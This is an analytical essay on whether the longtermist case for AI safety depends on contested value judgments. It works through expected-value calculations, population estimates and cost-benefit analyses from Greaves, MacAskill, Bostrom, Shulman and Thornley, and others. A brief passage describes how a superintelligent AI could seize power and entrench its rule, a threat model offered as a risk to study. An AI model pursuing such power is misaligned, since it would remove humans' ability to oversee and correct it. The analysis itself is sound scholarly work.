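# Does the Case for AI Safety Depend on Contested Values? Stated and Unstated Assumptions in Longtermist Reasoning

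## The argument and the value judgments in it

AI safety is the field of research that tries to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini 2025) defends almost exactly that definition. The definition covers algorithmic bias and privacy breaches as well as the possibility that people lose control of a future machine, and it includes no claim about the distant future. However, one of the best-known arguments for working on AI safety does include such a claim. According to this argument, an AI catastrophe could destroy a vast and valuable future, so preventing one should rank above almost everything else a government or donor could do.

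Most people who argue this way are longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism adds that long-run effects largely determine which present acts are best. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) states this view as two conditions on the most important decisions people now face. The first is that any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, meaning from about 100 years on. The second is that any such option does much more good in the far future than in the near future. A related term, macrostrategy, means the study of which large-scale choices made now most affect humanity's long-run prospects.

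An existential catastrophe is an event that causes human extinction or permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential, and existential risk is the chance of one. Shulman and Thornley note in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that a disaster does not qualify if humanity recovers from it, even after many millennia. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years at about 5%, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at only about 1 in 1,000.

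### Six premises

In the list below, factual premises are claims about what is or will be true, value premises are claims about what is good or what matters, and mixed premises combine both.

1. Advanced AI may cause an existential catastrophe. (Mixed)
2. Work done now can lower the chance of one. (Factual)
3. The future at stake is very large. (Mixed)
4. That future would be good on balance. (Mixed)
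5. Its loss would be a great moral loss, even if nobody is left to suffer it. (Value)
6. Acts should be ranked by their expected value. (Value)

Premise 1 is mostly a forecast. Ord puts existential risk from AI over the next century at 10%, which is a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 times a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, which Shulman and Thornley also cite, the median estimate was 5% for extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. Shulman and Thornley call the AI figures the most speculative of the estimates they use, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges a leading argument behind such figures, that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek power. The premise also involves a value judgment, because it depends on what counts as a "catastrophe". Whether everyone has died is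 a factual question, but whether a world run by thriving machines has lost most of its potential depends partly on what is worth having.

There is little evidence for premise 2. Greaves and MacAskill accept the premise but concede that no hard quantitative evidence exists on what AI safety work achieves for its cost. They rely instead on the judgment that such work is more likely to succeed than to backfire. Premise 3 depends on astronomy and demography, and on a decision about which beings count as future lives. Premise 4 depends on a forecast of how those lives will go, and on some standard for a life worth living.

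Premise 5 is purely a value judgment. The usual support for it is the total view, on which an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains, so adding good lives makes the world better. People who hold person-affecting views reject this. They think an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, and that never being born wrongs nobody. On the narrowest of these views, the present-people view, only the interests of people alive now count. Extinction would still be bad for everyone alive at the time, because they would die, but on person-affecting views the absence of the people who would have come later is not a further loss.

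The expected value in premise 6 is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-million chance of saving ten million lives has an expected value of ten lives saved. Some people who accept this reasoning about insurance are reluctant to use it when the probability is tiny and the possible benefit is enormous. Greaves and MacAskill regard this objection as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail.

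Even if an act is best, it does not follow that anyone ought to do it. Ordinary morality gives people some freedom to favour their own projects, and it forbids certain means however good the end. Greaves and MacAskill therefore add the premise that one ought to choose an option close to the best when a great deal is at stake, the sacrifice is comparatively minor and no serious prohibition applies. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, argues against a closely related principle, that high stakes make such freedoms and prohibitions insignificant.

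### The survival formula

The premises combine into a short formula:

value of an act = change in the probability of survival × value of the future if humanity survives

*The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, derives the formula above from the expected value of the future. That expected value is the chance of surviving this century times the value of the future if we survive, plus the chance of not surviving times the value of the future if we do not. Forethought stipulates that the extinction of all Earth-originating life has value 0 and that the best feasible future has value 1. "Survival" means that nothing has happened by 2100 to lock in a future worth 0. The second term is therefore 0, which leaves S × F, where S is the chance of surviving and F is the value of the future given survival. Forethought also assumes that present acts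 cannot change the odds of survival in later centuries. An act that raises S and leaves F unchanged is then worth the rise in S times F.

This product does not include the deaths of people alive today. Forethought puts everything before 2100 into a separate term, then sets that term aside, arguing that if longtermism is true, the best act overall must be close to the best for the future.

Actions can also change F. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and that a surviving civilisation would reach 10% of the best feasible value. Removing all the risk would then add 20 percentage points times 0.10, or 2% of the best feasible value. Raising the future's quality to the maximum without reducing the risk would add 72%, which is 36 times as much. MacAskill does not conclude that improving the future comes first, because it may be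 much harder to do, and he considers the two priorities roughly comparable. Still, someone could accept all six premises and doubt that preventing catastrophe is the best use of the next dollar.

The second factor in the formula has parts of its own:

value of the future = number of lives × average quality of a life × weight of each life

The number of future lives depends on how long civilisation lasts, how far it spreads and whether digital minds count. The quality of those lives can be negative, in which case the formula implies that extinction should not be prevented. Premise 5 concerns the weight given to each life. On the total view a future life weighs as much as a present one, and on the present-people view it weighs nothing. Pure time discounting, which gives well-being less weight merely because it comes later, gives a future life a weight between the two. At a discount rate of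 1% a year, a life lived a thousand years from now has less than a twenty-thousandth of the weight of a life today.

Two prospects for a world of 8 billion people show how much weight future lives carry in the argument. In the first, there is a 5% chance that everyone dies. In the second, 5% of people, chosen by lot, are certain to die. Each living person faces a 5% chance of death in both cases, and the expected number of deaths among them is 400 million. Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate of the number of future lives is 100 trillion. Assume that the certain deaths, terrible as they are, leave that number unchanged.

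| Who counts | Expected loss from a 5% chance that everyone dies | Loss from the certain death of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 400 million lives | 400 million lives |
| People alive now, and future people at a thousandth of the weight | 5.4 billion lives | 400 million lives |
| People alive now, and future people at full weight | About 5 trillion lives | 400 million lives |

If future people are given full weight, the gamble is about 12,500 times worse than the certain loss. The risk of extinction would have to fall from 5% to about 1 in 250,000 for the two prospects to be equally bad. Even the tie in the first row depends on a value judgment, because it compares the prospects by expected deaths. Someone who thinks it especially bad for everybody to die at once, or who is more averse to risk than expected value allows, could prefer the certain loss even if they gave future people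 no weight.

### Three conclusions, and what "depends on" means

People draw conclusions of very different strength from this argument. The modest conclusion is that society should spend much more on preventing AI catastrophe, and the priority conclusion is that this should come before almost every other good cause. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a version of the priority conclusion for existential risk in general. In a passage reproduced in the Alignment Forum's entry *Existential risk*, he wrote that reducing that risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for standard utilitarians, who aim to maximize total well-being.

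The delay conclusion is that advanced AI should be delayed for safety even if people alive now lose a great deal. As Shulman and Thornley explain, this follows if the non-existence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, because even a tiny cut in existential risk would then justify extreme sacrifices. Governments could cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay researchers large salaries for doing something other than building risky technology. Very cautious regulation might deprive people alive now of cures that the technology would have brought them. Shulman and Thornley call this "overshooting", and they count it against the longtermist argument as a guide for democratic governments, since voters would never accept such sacrifices.

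Whether the case for AI safety depends on contested values therefore varies with the conclusion at issue. An argument depends on all of its premises, but its conclusion may not, because a different argument can support it. Without premise 5, for example, the argument above fails, but the modest conclusion can still stand. Shulman and Thornley reach it by counting only the deaths of people alive today, at the prices that US agencies already use to value small reductions in risk. All three conclusions need some form of premises 1 and 2, because spending money on a risk is pointless if the risk does not exist or nobody can reduce it. The modest conclusion can rest on a weak form, in which AI threatens a great many deaths, whether or not humanity would recover.

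Longtermism also depends on the case for AI risk, because many longtermists name AI as the leading source of existential risk this century. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* points out that doubts about AI risk are therefore also doubts about longtermism, and that they make work on poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive.

It is harder to tell which value judgments the stronger conclusions depend on. Greaves and MacAskill classify the assumptions behind their own case by how essential they are. They call the total view and the use of expected value inessential, and say they adopted them to keep the calculation simple. They call a zero rate of pure time discounting "near-essential", and say their treatment of very small probabilities may turn out to be essential.

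Premise 5 relies heavily on the total view, but the argument can do without that view because an AI takeover need not leave the future empty. A superintelligent system might settle the stars with an immense workforce of digital minds, whose lives might be good or wretched. One can want their lives to go better without thinking that it is good to create them. A less disputed judgment can then replace premise 5, that if a large population will exist anyway, it is better for it to be well off. (Some narrow person-affecting views reject even this, since the two futures would contain different individuals. Greaves and MacAskill find those views implausible precisely because the views reject it.) This version of the argument requires a future crowded with minds under AI rule. It also requires digital minds to matter morally, at least if they make up most of that population, and that is itself a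 contested value judgment.

This substitution may also be happening in practice. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, reports a marked shift in longtermists' focus over the last few years towards AI risks other than extinction. She is unsure how much of the shift reflects new evidence and how much is sociological. If the shift is real, premise 5 is less relevant to what longtermists now work on than the classic argument suggests.

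### Hidden premises

An argument can depend on a premise its author never states. Matthew Barnett argues in *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* that this is true of the usual longtermist case for delay. Although the case is taken for straightforward utilitarian reasoning, he argues, it rests mainly on a preference for preserving the human species, even where that conflicts with the well-being of all sentient beings, including future AIs. If he is right, the case needs a seventh premise, and its defenders should state it and argue for it.

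Definitions can also contain an unstated premise. Bostrom's early paper *Existential Risks* defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Machines built on Earth are arguably Earth-originating intelligent life. If AI replaces humanity and flourishes, this may not be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, but it is one under any definition that includes human extinction. Greaves and MacAskill widen the word "human" to cover non-biological descendants of comparable moral status. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the rival definitions, some based on lost potential and others on lost expected value. Applying either kind requires some idea of what is valuable.

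The name of a field can also carry a value judgment. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that researchers often describe the goal of AI safety in terms of catastrophic risks from future systems. Describing it this way makes bias and privacy marginal concerns before anyone has compared the harms.

Value judgments are hardest to notice in numbers. Greaves and MacAskill reproduce an estimate that a civilisation confined to Earth has 100 trillion lives ahead of it, or a million trillion if digital life is possible. The difference is partly a technical forecast, but the extra factor of 10,000 belongs in the calculation only if a digital life counts for as much as a human one.

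Forethought's formula contains a subtler value judgment in its definition of survival. Because few futures are worth exactly nothing, Forethought relaxes the definition so that humanity fails to "survive" if something all but guarantees a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero, on a scale where the best feasible future is 100%. Suppose that the best feasible future fills a galaxy and that value is proportional to the number of good lives. Then a future in which humanity stays on Earth for good, with ten billion happy people in every century for a million years, falls within that range, and the formula treats it as a catastrophe on a par with extinction.

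## The case from the value of the long future

Greaves and MacAskill name Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) as a precedent for their argument. Bostrom pointed out that stars are already burning energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support happy lives, and he estimated how many lives would be lost with each second of delay in settling space.

Bostrom's estimate covers the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains the Milky Way. The supercluster has roughly 10¹³ stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros). A computer built around one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷. Each star could then support 10²⁵ simulated people, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If each of them lives for a century, every century of delay means the loss of 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubt that simulated people are possible,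 Bostrom also supposes 10 billion biological humans around each star. The supercluster would then hold 10²³ people, a quadrillion times fewer, and the loss would still be more than ten trillion lives a second.

Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up progress, even though these numbers seem to favour the fastest possible progress, because a civilisation can also fail to reach the stars at all. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas anything people do now might delay settlement by years or decades. If the resources last a billion years, arriving 10 million years late wastes 1% of them, and a one-point rise in the chance of never arriving causes about the same expected loss. Bostrom therefore claims that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

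The number of lives does not affect this comparison, because it multiplies the losses from delay and from failure equally. Someone who thinks digital minds are worthless should rank safety above speed by the same margin as someone who counts every one of them. The length of the future matters, but only a very short future would reverse the ranking. If civilisation stays on Earth and ends after a million years regardless, reducing the risk of failure by one percentage point is worth 10,000 years of delay. If later dangers would end civilisation within a thousand years, the same reduction is worth about ten years of delay.

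Bostrom states the values behind this. He assumes that future lives would be worth living, and that a person's well-being counts no less if many other people are also happy or if it comes later. He argues that the conclusion would still hold if well-being included friendship, character and beauty, if some goods did not add up across people, or if future well-being were modestly discounted. A person-affecting view changes the conclusion more. Bostrom thinks people who hold this view must weigh safety against speed, because people alive now will die of old age if the technology comes too late.

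Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the value lost through delay. Later writers mostly use it to mean the value lost by never expanding, or by expanding badly, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* points out. Bostrom himself moved in that direction in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which argues that, even on his most conservative assumptions, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point does as much good as saving 100 million lives. This implies a future of 10¹⁶ lives, which Greaves and Tarsney call a typical lower-end estimate in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*.

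In his 2013 thesis, Nick Beckstead made the broader claim that what matters most is doing what is best for humanity's long-term trajectory. A trajectory can improve even if the odds of survival stay the same, and much of the later work uses this point.

### How many lives are at stake

Population size matters when safety competes with other good causes, such as malaria prevention. Greaves and MacAskill take six scenarios from Newberry, who estimated how many lives each could support and for how long.

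| Scenario | Duration | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 1 million years | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth only, with digital minds | 1 million years | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10 billion years | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 1 billion years | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10 trillion years | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10 trillion years | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

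The top and bottom rows differ by 31 orders of magnitude. Including digital minds multiplies the total by a thousand in the Solar System and by a billion in the Milky Way.

The expected number of future lives depends mostly on the largest scenario that has any real chance of happening. Greaves and MacAskill note that a 0.01% chance of biological humans filling the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to the expected total. Pessimistic assumptions change the total far less, since even a 50% chance that nobody lives in the future only halves it. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that any reasonable estimate of the expected total is at least 10²⁴.

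They also see a weakness in this, because the case would then rest on tiny probabilities of highly speculative futures. So they repeat their calculations with a "low" estimate of 10¹⁸ and a "restricted" estimate of 10¹⁴. The low estimate corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance that biological humans settle the Solar System. The restricted estimate assumes no chance of space settlement or digital minds. It does not depend on humanity lasting a million years, since the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper reaches the same 10¹⁴ from a 0.1% chance of lasting a billion years with ten billion lives per century.

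### The AI calculation

Future people, however many there are, matter to a decision only if it can affect them, and the effects of most acts fade. Greaves and MacAskill reply that some conditions, which they call "persistent states", last for an extremely long time once the world enters them. Extinction is the obvious example. Rule by a superintelligent AI could be another, because such a ruler would not age, could copy itself and could watch every part of society. An AI might seize power in pursuit of its own aims, or an authoritarian government might use AI to dominate the world, after which its leader could hand power to a successor system built with his goals.

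Their benchmark for near-term good is distributing bednets against malaria, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

1. Expert judgment tends to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI at 1–10%. They assume only 0.1% over the coming century, for a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction.
2. They estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of these catastrophes.
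3. The billion dollars therefore lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points, and each $100 lowers it by one part in a trillion.
4. They multiply this by the number of future lives.

They make similar calculations for pandemics and asteroids. The table gives the equivalent number of lives saved per $100, with the near-term benefit of bednets for comparison.

| Spending on | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
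|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the main estimate, every intervention beats bednets by a huge margin, but on the restricted estimate only AI safety does. (NASA's earlier asteroid survey would also have beaten them, at 0.05 lives per $100, but that work is done.) The AI row has the least evidence behind it. The asteroid row uses a costed search and a collision risk of 1 in 150 million over the next century, from Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), and the pandemic row uses published risk models and World Bank spending figures. Nobody has comparable data for the 1% in step 2. The paper's claim that strong longtermism still holds on a modest estimate of the future's size therefore depends on a judgment about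 how effective AI safety work is.

If that judgment is right, the future need only hold 25 billion lives for AI safety spending to match bednets, and ten billion lives a century would supply that in 250 years. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the same method gives 0.008 lives per $100, about a third of the figure for bednets. But that result uses the deliberately cautious 0.1% risk. At a 5% risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone within their lifetimes, it rises to 0.4 lives per $100, 16 times the figure for bednets. The calculation may therefore need future people only because it assumes such a low risk.

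The population figure has also changed greatly between versions of the argument. The critical essay *Against Longtermism* quotes an earlier version, which used a quadrillion (10¹⁵) future lives and the same 0.001-percentage-point reduction in risk for $1 billion, or 1,000 lives per $100. The 2021 figure of a trillion lives per $100 is a billion times larger, entirely because the number of future lives increased.

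Greaves and MacAskill also work out what a sceptic would have to believe. If the future holds 10¹⁴ lives, the risk is 0.001%, and $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that risk, then $100 saves 0.001 lives, fewer than it would save if spent on bednets. They call this combination of assumptions unreasonable but grant that the matter is contentious. However, a sceptic does not need assumptions this extreme. On the restricted estimate, a sceptic can accept the 0.1% risk and needs only to believe that the money does less than a four-thousandth of what Greaves and MacAskill suppose. That is hardly absurd, since the money would fund research on a technology that does not yet exist.

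Their 1% also depends on how little others were spending. As of 2021, the Open Philanthropy Project, the only major foundation with a focus on AI risk, spent less than $30 million a year on it. Greaves and MacAskill call this neglect crucial to their argument, so the next billion dollars should achieve less than the first. They are unsure whether strong longtermism would still hold if a tenth of world output already went to the best long-term projects.

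Longtermists also argue that even if no current project is good enough, society could pay for research into better ones or put money into a fund to be spent when a good opportunity arises. A critic who thinks we cannot influence the far future must then hold that no such opportunity exists now and that almost certainly none will arise later.

### Dropping the total view

Besides expected value and the total view, Greaves and MacAskill assume that near-future and far-future value can be added together. They argue that their conclusion would still hold under several changes to their assumptions. Risk aversion should strengthen it, since the projects in question prevent disasters. Giving extra weight to the worse off should make little difference. They reply to critics of the total view that safety work can improve an AI-ruled future that would be heavily populated anyway.

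This reply is powerful if the population is large enough. Suppose there are 10¹⁸ lives, the low estimate, and AI rule makes each one worse by only a thousandth of the value of a good life. On the paper's figures for risk and spending, $100 still does as much good as saving 1,000 lives. This result doesn't require counting it as a loss that some people are never born.

This argument does not work on the restricted estimate, at least for an AI takeover. That estimate assigns no probability to digital minds, so a ruling AI's workforce would contain nobody whose life could go well or badly. If the AI has also killed all humans, no large population remains to benefit, and the loss is again that future people never exist. Greaves and MacAskill say their case holds even if the future population is small, and also holds without the total view. It can hold under both conditions at once for a lasting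 dictatorship over humans, but not for a takeover that kills everyone.

AI safety work also does not necessarily protect the welfare of the minds that the argument now relies on. Greaves and MacAskill describe safety research as trying to make AI systems do what people intend, but a civilisation with perfectly obedient AI could still treat its digital workers badly. On a person-affecting view that counts digital minds, their argument seems to support work on the treatment of those minds, and on preventing dictatorship, more directly than it supports work on control.

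Finally, the paper claims that the case for AI safety holds even if civilisation's future would be bad on balance, because safety work can improve a civilisation that will exist either way. But the same work makes it less likely that AI wipes everyone out and leaves nothing behind. If the future would be bad on balance, reducing that risk is harmful, and the paper does not estimate whether this harm is larger than the benefit of improving the future.

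### Improving the future instead of securing it

MacAskill's case for improving the future's quality conflicts with Bostrom's "maxipok" rule of thumb. Under this rule, people acting for the impartial good should maximise the chance of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, argues against maxipok.

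They divide the value of an act into two parts. S and F are the factors of the survival formula, with survival now meaning that humanity avoids existential catastrophe. The subscript 0 stands for doing nothing and 1 for doing the act:

gain = (S₁ − S₀) × F₀ + S₁ × (F₁ − F₀)

Under Maxipok, only the first part counts. In their example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and make civilisation 5% worse for as long as it lasts. The first part of the formula is a gain of 1% of F₀ and the second is a loss of 5%, so the government makes the world 4% worse off but is still the better choice under Maxipok.

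The rule would be safe if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best, and if no act could produce anything in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption "Dichotomy" and consider three defences of it.

One defence is that any decent civilisation will converge on something near the best, because as people grow rich they will satisfy their selfish wants and spend the rest of their wealth on doing good. Forethought replies that some selfish wants can never be fully satisfied, such as the wish to live as long as possible. People may also be wrong about what is good and spend their wealth on building endless temples, and an immortal dictator might know what is good but not care about it.

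Another defence is that value has an upper limit. A world of a hundred billion free and happy people seems close to as good as a future can be, and few would trade it for a gamble with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something better. The remaining defence is that the best use of resources is so much better than nearly all others that the others have almost no value in comparison.

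MacAskill and Assadi find all three inadequate. They add that different groups may end up dividing the universe's resources, producing middling futures, and that Dichotomy fails once one allows for uncertainty about facts and values. A reader commenting on the forum version, *Against Maxipok*, objects that maxipok may still be a useful heuristic even if it is false as a strict claim. That seems right for choices like most spending on biosecurity, where the two parts of the formula do not conflict. The heuristic is less helpful for AI, where proposals to reduce the risk often involve concentrating power.

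This work widens the priorities for AI beyond preventing takeover. Forethought expects that the arrival of artificial general intelligence could settle values, institutions and the distribution of power more or less permanently. People could also try to stop any one country or company from dominating the technology, postpone decisions about who owns space, or influence what rights digital beings receive.

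The case for improving a future that will exist anyway relies less on premise 5, but it requires a much more detailed account of which futures are better, because it has to rank good futures against each other. MacAskill suggests that a common-sense utopia may be far closer in value to today's world than to the best feasible future. This is false on a view that sets a low ceiling on how good a future can be. If we keep his 80% chance of survival but assume that a surviving civilisation would reach 90% of the best feasible value instead of 10%, removing all the risk adds 18% of that value, while perfecting the future adds only 8%, so survival is again the higher priority.

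MacAskill says his case does not require consequentialism (the view that only outcomes make acts right or wrong) or a belief in objective moral facts. He also warns against committing to any one picture of an ideal future. He proposes aiming for "viatopia", a condition in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish and society can still work out what future it wants. People with different values could share that goal, though it favours those who value open debate over those who think they already know what the ideal future is.

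MacAskill now groups misaligned AI takeover with extinction, as a future of roughly zero value, which fits awkwardly with the 2021 paper. That paper's argument for dropping the total view needed AI-ruled futures to contain vast numbers of beings whose lives could go better or worse. If a takeover has no value because no such beings would exist, then preventing it is good because of the lives that would otherwise be missing, and the case for doing so needs the total view or something close to it. If it has no value because the lives in it are barely worth living, the 2021 argument still works. Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill's co-author on two of the essays, explained in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that they left out futures worse than nothing to keep the argument focused, and that neither of them thinks such futures are negligible.

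MacAskill has since looked for an alternative to the total view. His draft *The Saturation View* (Forethought, 2026) grants that there are fairly strong arguments for the total view but objects that it favours a universe full of copies. Raising everyone in a varied world of good lives to the level of the best-off person would improve that world. The result would have the same levels of well-being as a world made up only of copies of that person, so if nothing but levels of well-being matters, the world of copies is better than the original varied one. MacAskill finds this hard to believe. On his alternative, very similar good experiences add less and less value as they multiply, up to a limit.

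He does not ask anyone to accept the view outright, and he admits that its implications for very bad worlds are hard to accept. But the view would change how to read the population table. When few lives are near-duplicates, it behaves much like the total view, so losing an ordinary human future would still be a very great loss. The 10⁴⁵ lives in the last row would be worth vastly more than the 10¹⁴ in the first only if they were also vastly more varied, and they might not be, because digital minds are the easiest kind to copy.

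## The case from the interests of people alive today

Shulman and Thornley reach the modest conclusion without giving future generations any weight. They rely on cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already use to decide whether a road-safety rule or a pollution limit is worth its cost.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, whether or not humanity recovers, and they consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They use Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 5% for a full-scale nuclear war, 3% for an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic and 10% for one from AI. Together these give a 17% chance of a global catastrophe in that period, or about 1.85% in the next decade if every decade is equally risky. World population should stay under 9 billion until 2035, so a global catastrophe would kill at least five people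 in nine. The average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

### The $646 billion calculation

Shulman and Thornley list measures that the United States could fund over the next decade. Most of the money would go to biosecurity, with about $176 billion for measures such as prototype vaccines and better protective equipment, and about $122 billion for a network that monitors waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. Up to $10 billion would go to measures against nuclear war, and up to another $10 billion to AI safety research and governance. The total is about $320 billion, and they allow for $400 billion.

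They expect the whole programme to cut the decade's risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They have no model for this number. They ask the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds that match ours on the available evidence, and they claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

Shulman and Thornley price the benefit using the value of a statistical life, which is the total a group would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one death on average. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 10,000, the value is $7 million. American agencies estimate this value mainly from the extra wages people get for dangerous work. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, in a range that starts at about $7 million. Shulman and Thornley use the lower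 figure.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in each American's risk of death this decade | 0.1 percentage points × 5/9 | About 0.055 percentage points |
| American lives saved, on average | × 330 million people | 181,500 |
| Value if the benefit came at once | × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value if it comes after ten years, discounted at 7% a year | ÷ 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion |

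The programme is therefore worth about $246 billion more than it costs, even assuming that the government pays for everything at the start and gets the whole benefit at the end. About a fifth of the years of life saved would go to people who are not yet Americans or not yet born. Leaving them out lowers the benefit to $517 billion, still more than the cost.

Shulman and Thornley think the true benefit is much larger. With a life valued at $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is about $8 trillion, 20 times the cost, if the programme cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points. But a cut that large would remove more than a quarter of the decade's risk, which is a lot to expect of measures that nobody has tried against a catastrophe on this scale.

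### The AI part on its own

Biosecurity takes up about 94% of the itemised budget, and Shulman and Thornley have a separate argument for it that doesn't depend on forecasting unprecedented events. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so lowering the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the biosecurity measures cost. There is no such record of AI disasters, so a reader could accept the calculation for the whole programme and still wonder whether the AI money was well spent.

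By the same figures, if cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, then spending $400 billion breaks even at a cut of 0.062 points, or about 1 in 1,600. The $10 billion for AI breaks even at 0.0015 points, or about 1 in 65,000. At that point, each American pays $30 over the decade to lower their own chance of dying by about 1 in 116,000. Counting only Americans alive now raises the required cut in risk to about 1 in 52,000.

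If Ord is right about the risk, this threshold is easy to meet. His estimate of 10% for the century is about 1% per decade, so the $10 billion would need to reduce that risk by only about one part in 700. However, his estimate covers every kind of existential catastrophe from AI, including a takeover that leaves most people alive but permanently powerless. Shulman and Thornley treat all of it as the risk of a disaster that kills at least 5 billion people. A calculation that puts a dollar value on deaths should include only the lethal part, and nobody knows how large that part is.

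### Good value, but perhaps not the best

Passing a cost-benefit test in a rich country is much easier than beating the best charities. At $4,000 per life, $10 billion spent on bednets would save 2.5 million people. If an AI catastrophe would kill 5 billion people, spending the same amount on AI safety would have to cut the decade's risk by 0.05 percentage points, or 1 in 2,000, to save as many in expectation. That is more than 30 times the reduction needed to pass the cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley's argument is about what governments should fund. On its own, it supports the modest conclusion but not the priority conclusion.

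Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, reached a similar conclusion with a shorter calculation. At the time, 7.6 billion people were alive, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so the death of everyone would destroy about 247 billion years of life. Lewis assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly, and a project costing $1 billion a year that removes a hundredth of each year's risk. This gives about 247,000 years of life saved for each year's spending, or about $4,000 per year of life. Lewis's own model uses ranges for the inputs and gives a cost per year of life from $1,500 to $26,000, with a mean of $9,200.

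That compares well with what rich countries pay for extra healthcare but badly with the best global health work. If a bednet programme saves a child's life for $4,000 and the child lives another 60 years, each year costs under $70. Lewis adds that it would be suspicious if preventing extinction were the most cost-effective option on a person-affecting view as well as on the total view. The estimate is also for a single year's effort. On the present-people view, the same project would be worth less ten years later, because some of the people it was meant to protect would have died and people born in the meantime would not count. A person-affecting view that includes everyone who will exist whatever we do extends further into the future. On that view, planting a bomb timed to go off in a thousand years still wrongs the people it kills.

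Lewis's factual assumptions differ from Greaves and MacAskill's far more than their moral starting points would suggest. Lewis assumed ten times the risk that Greaves and MacAskill used in their AI calculation, but also that the same spending would reduce it by only a hundredth of the proportion they assumed. Counting only people alive today, their inputs give a cost of about $12,500 per life, and Lewis's give about $130,000. This tenfold gap has nothing to do with population ethics. As Lewis says, someone who thinks the risk is much higher, or much easier to reduce, could find that reducing it offers the best opportunities even on a person-affecting view.

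### How much to spend

Shulman and Thornley ask whether a particular programme is worth its cost, while the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) asks how much spending would be best in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk*. Jones starts from the value that American agencies put on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). He compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, although he does not claim that this was the right amount.

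In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety. At the end of a period, usually ten years, AI either kills everyone or does not. The person chooses the spending that maximises

utility of consumption now + (1 − risk) × discounted value of the rest of life

and the risk falls with spending along this curve:

risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money could remove, x is the amount spent and α is how well the spending works. In Jones's baseline, the risk is 1%, half of it is avoidable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. Jones assumes in this model that AI will be built, but weighed its benefits against the risk in a 2024 model.

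On these assumptions, Jones finds that it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best amount falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is halved, and to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is avoidable. Because the inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP across these runs. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of them and zero in 33.1%, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

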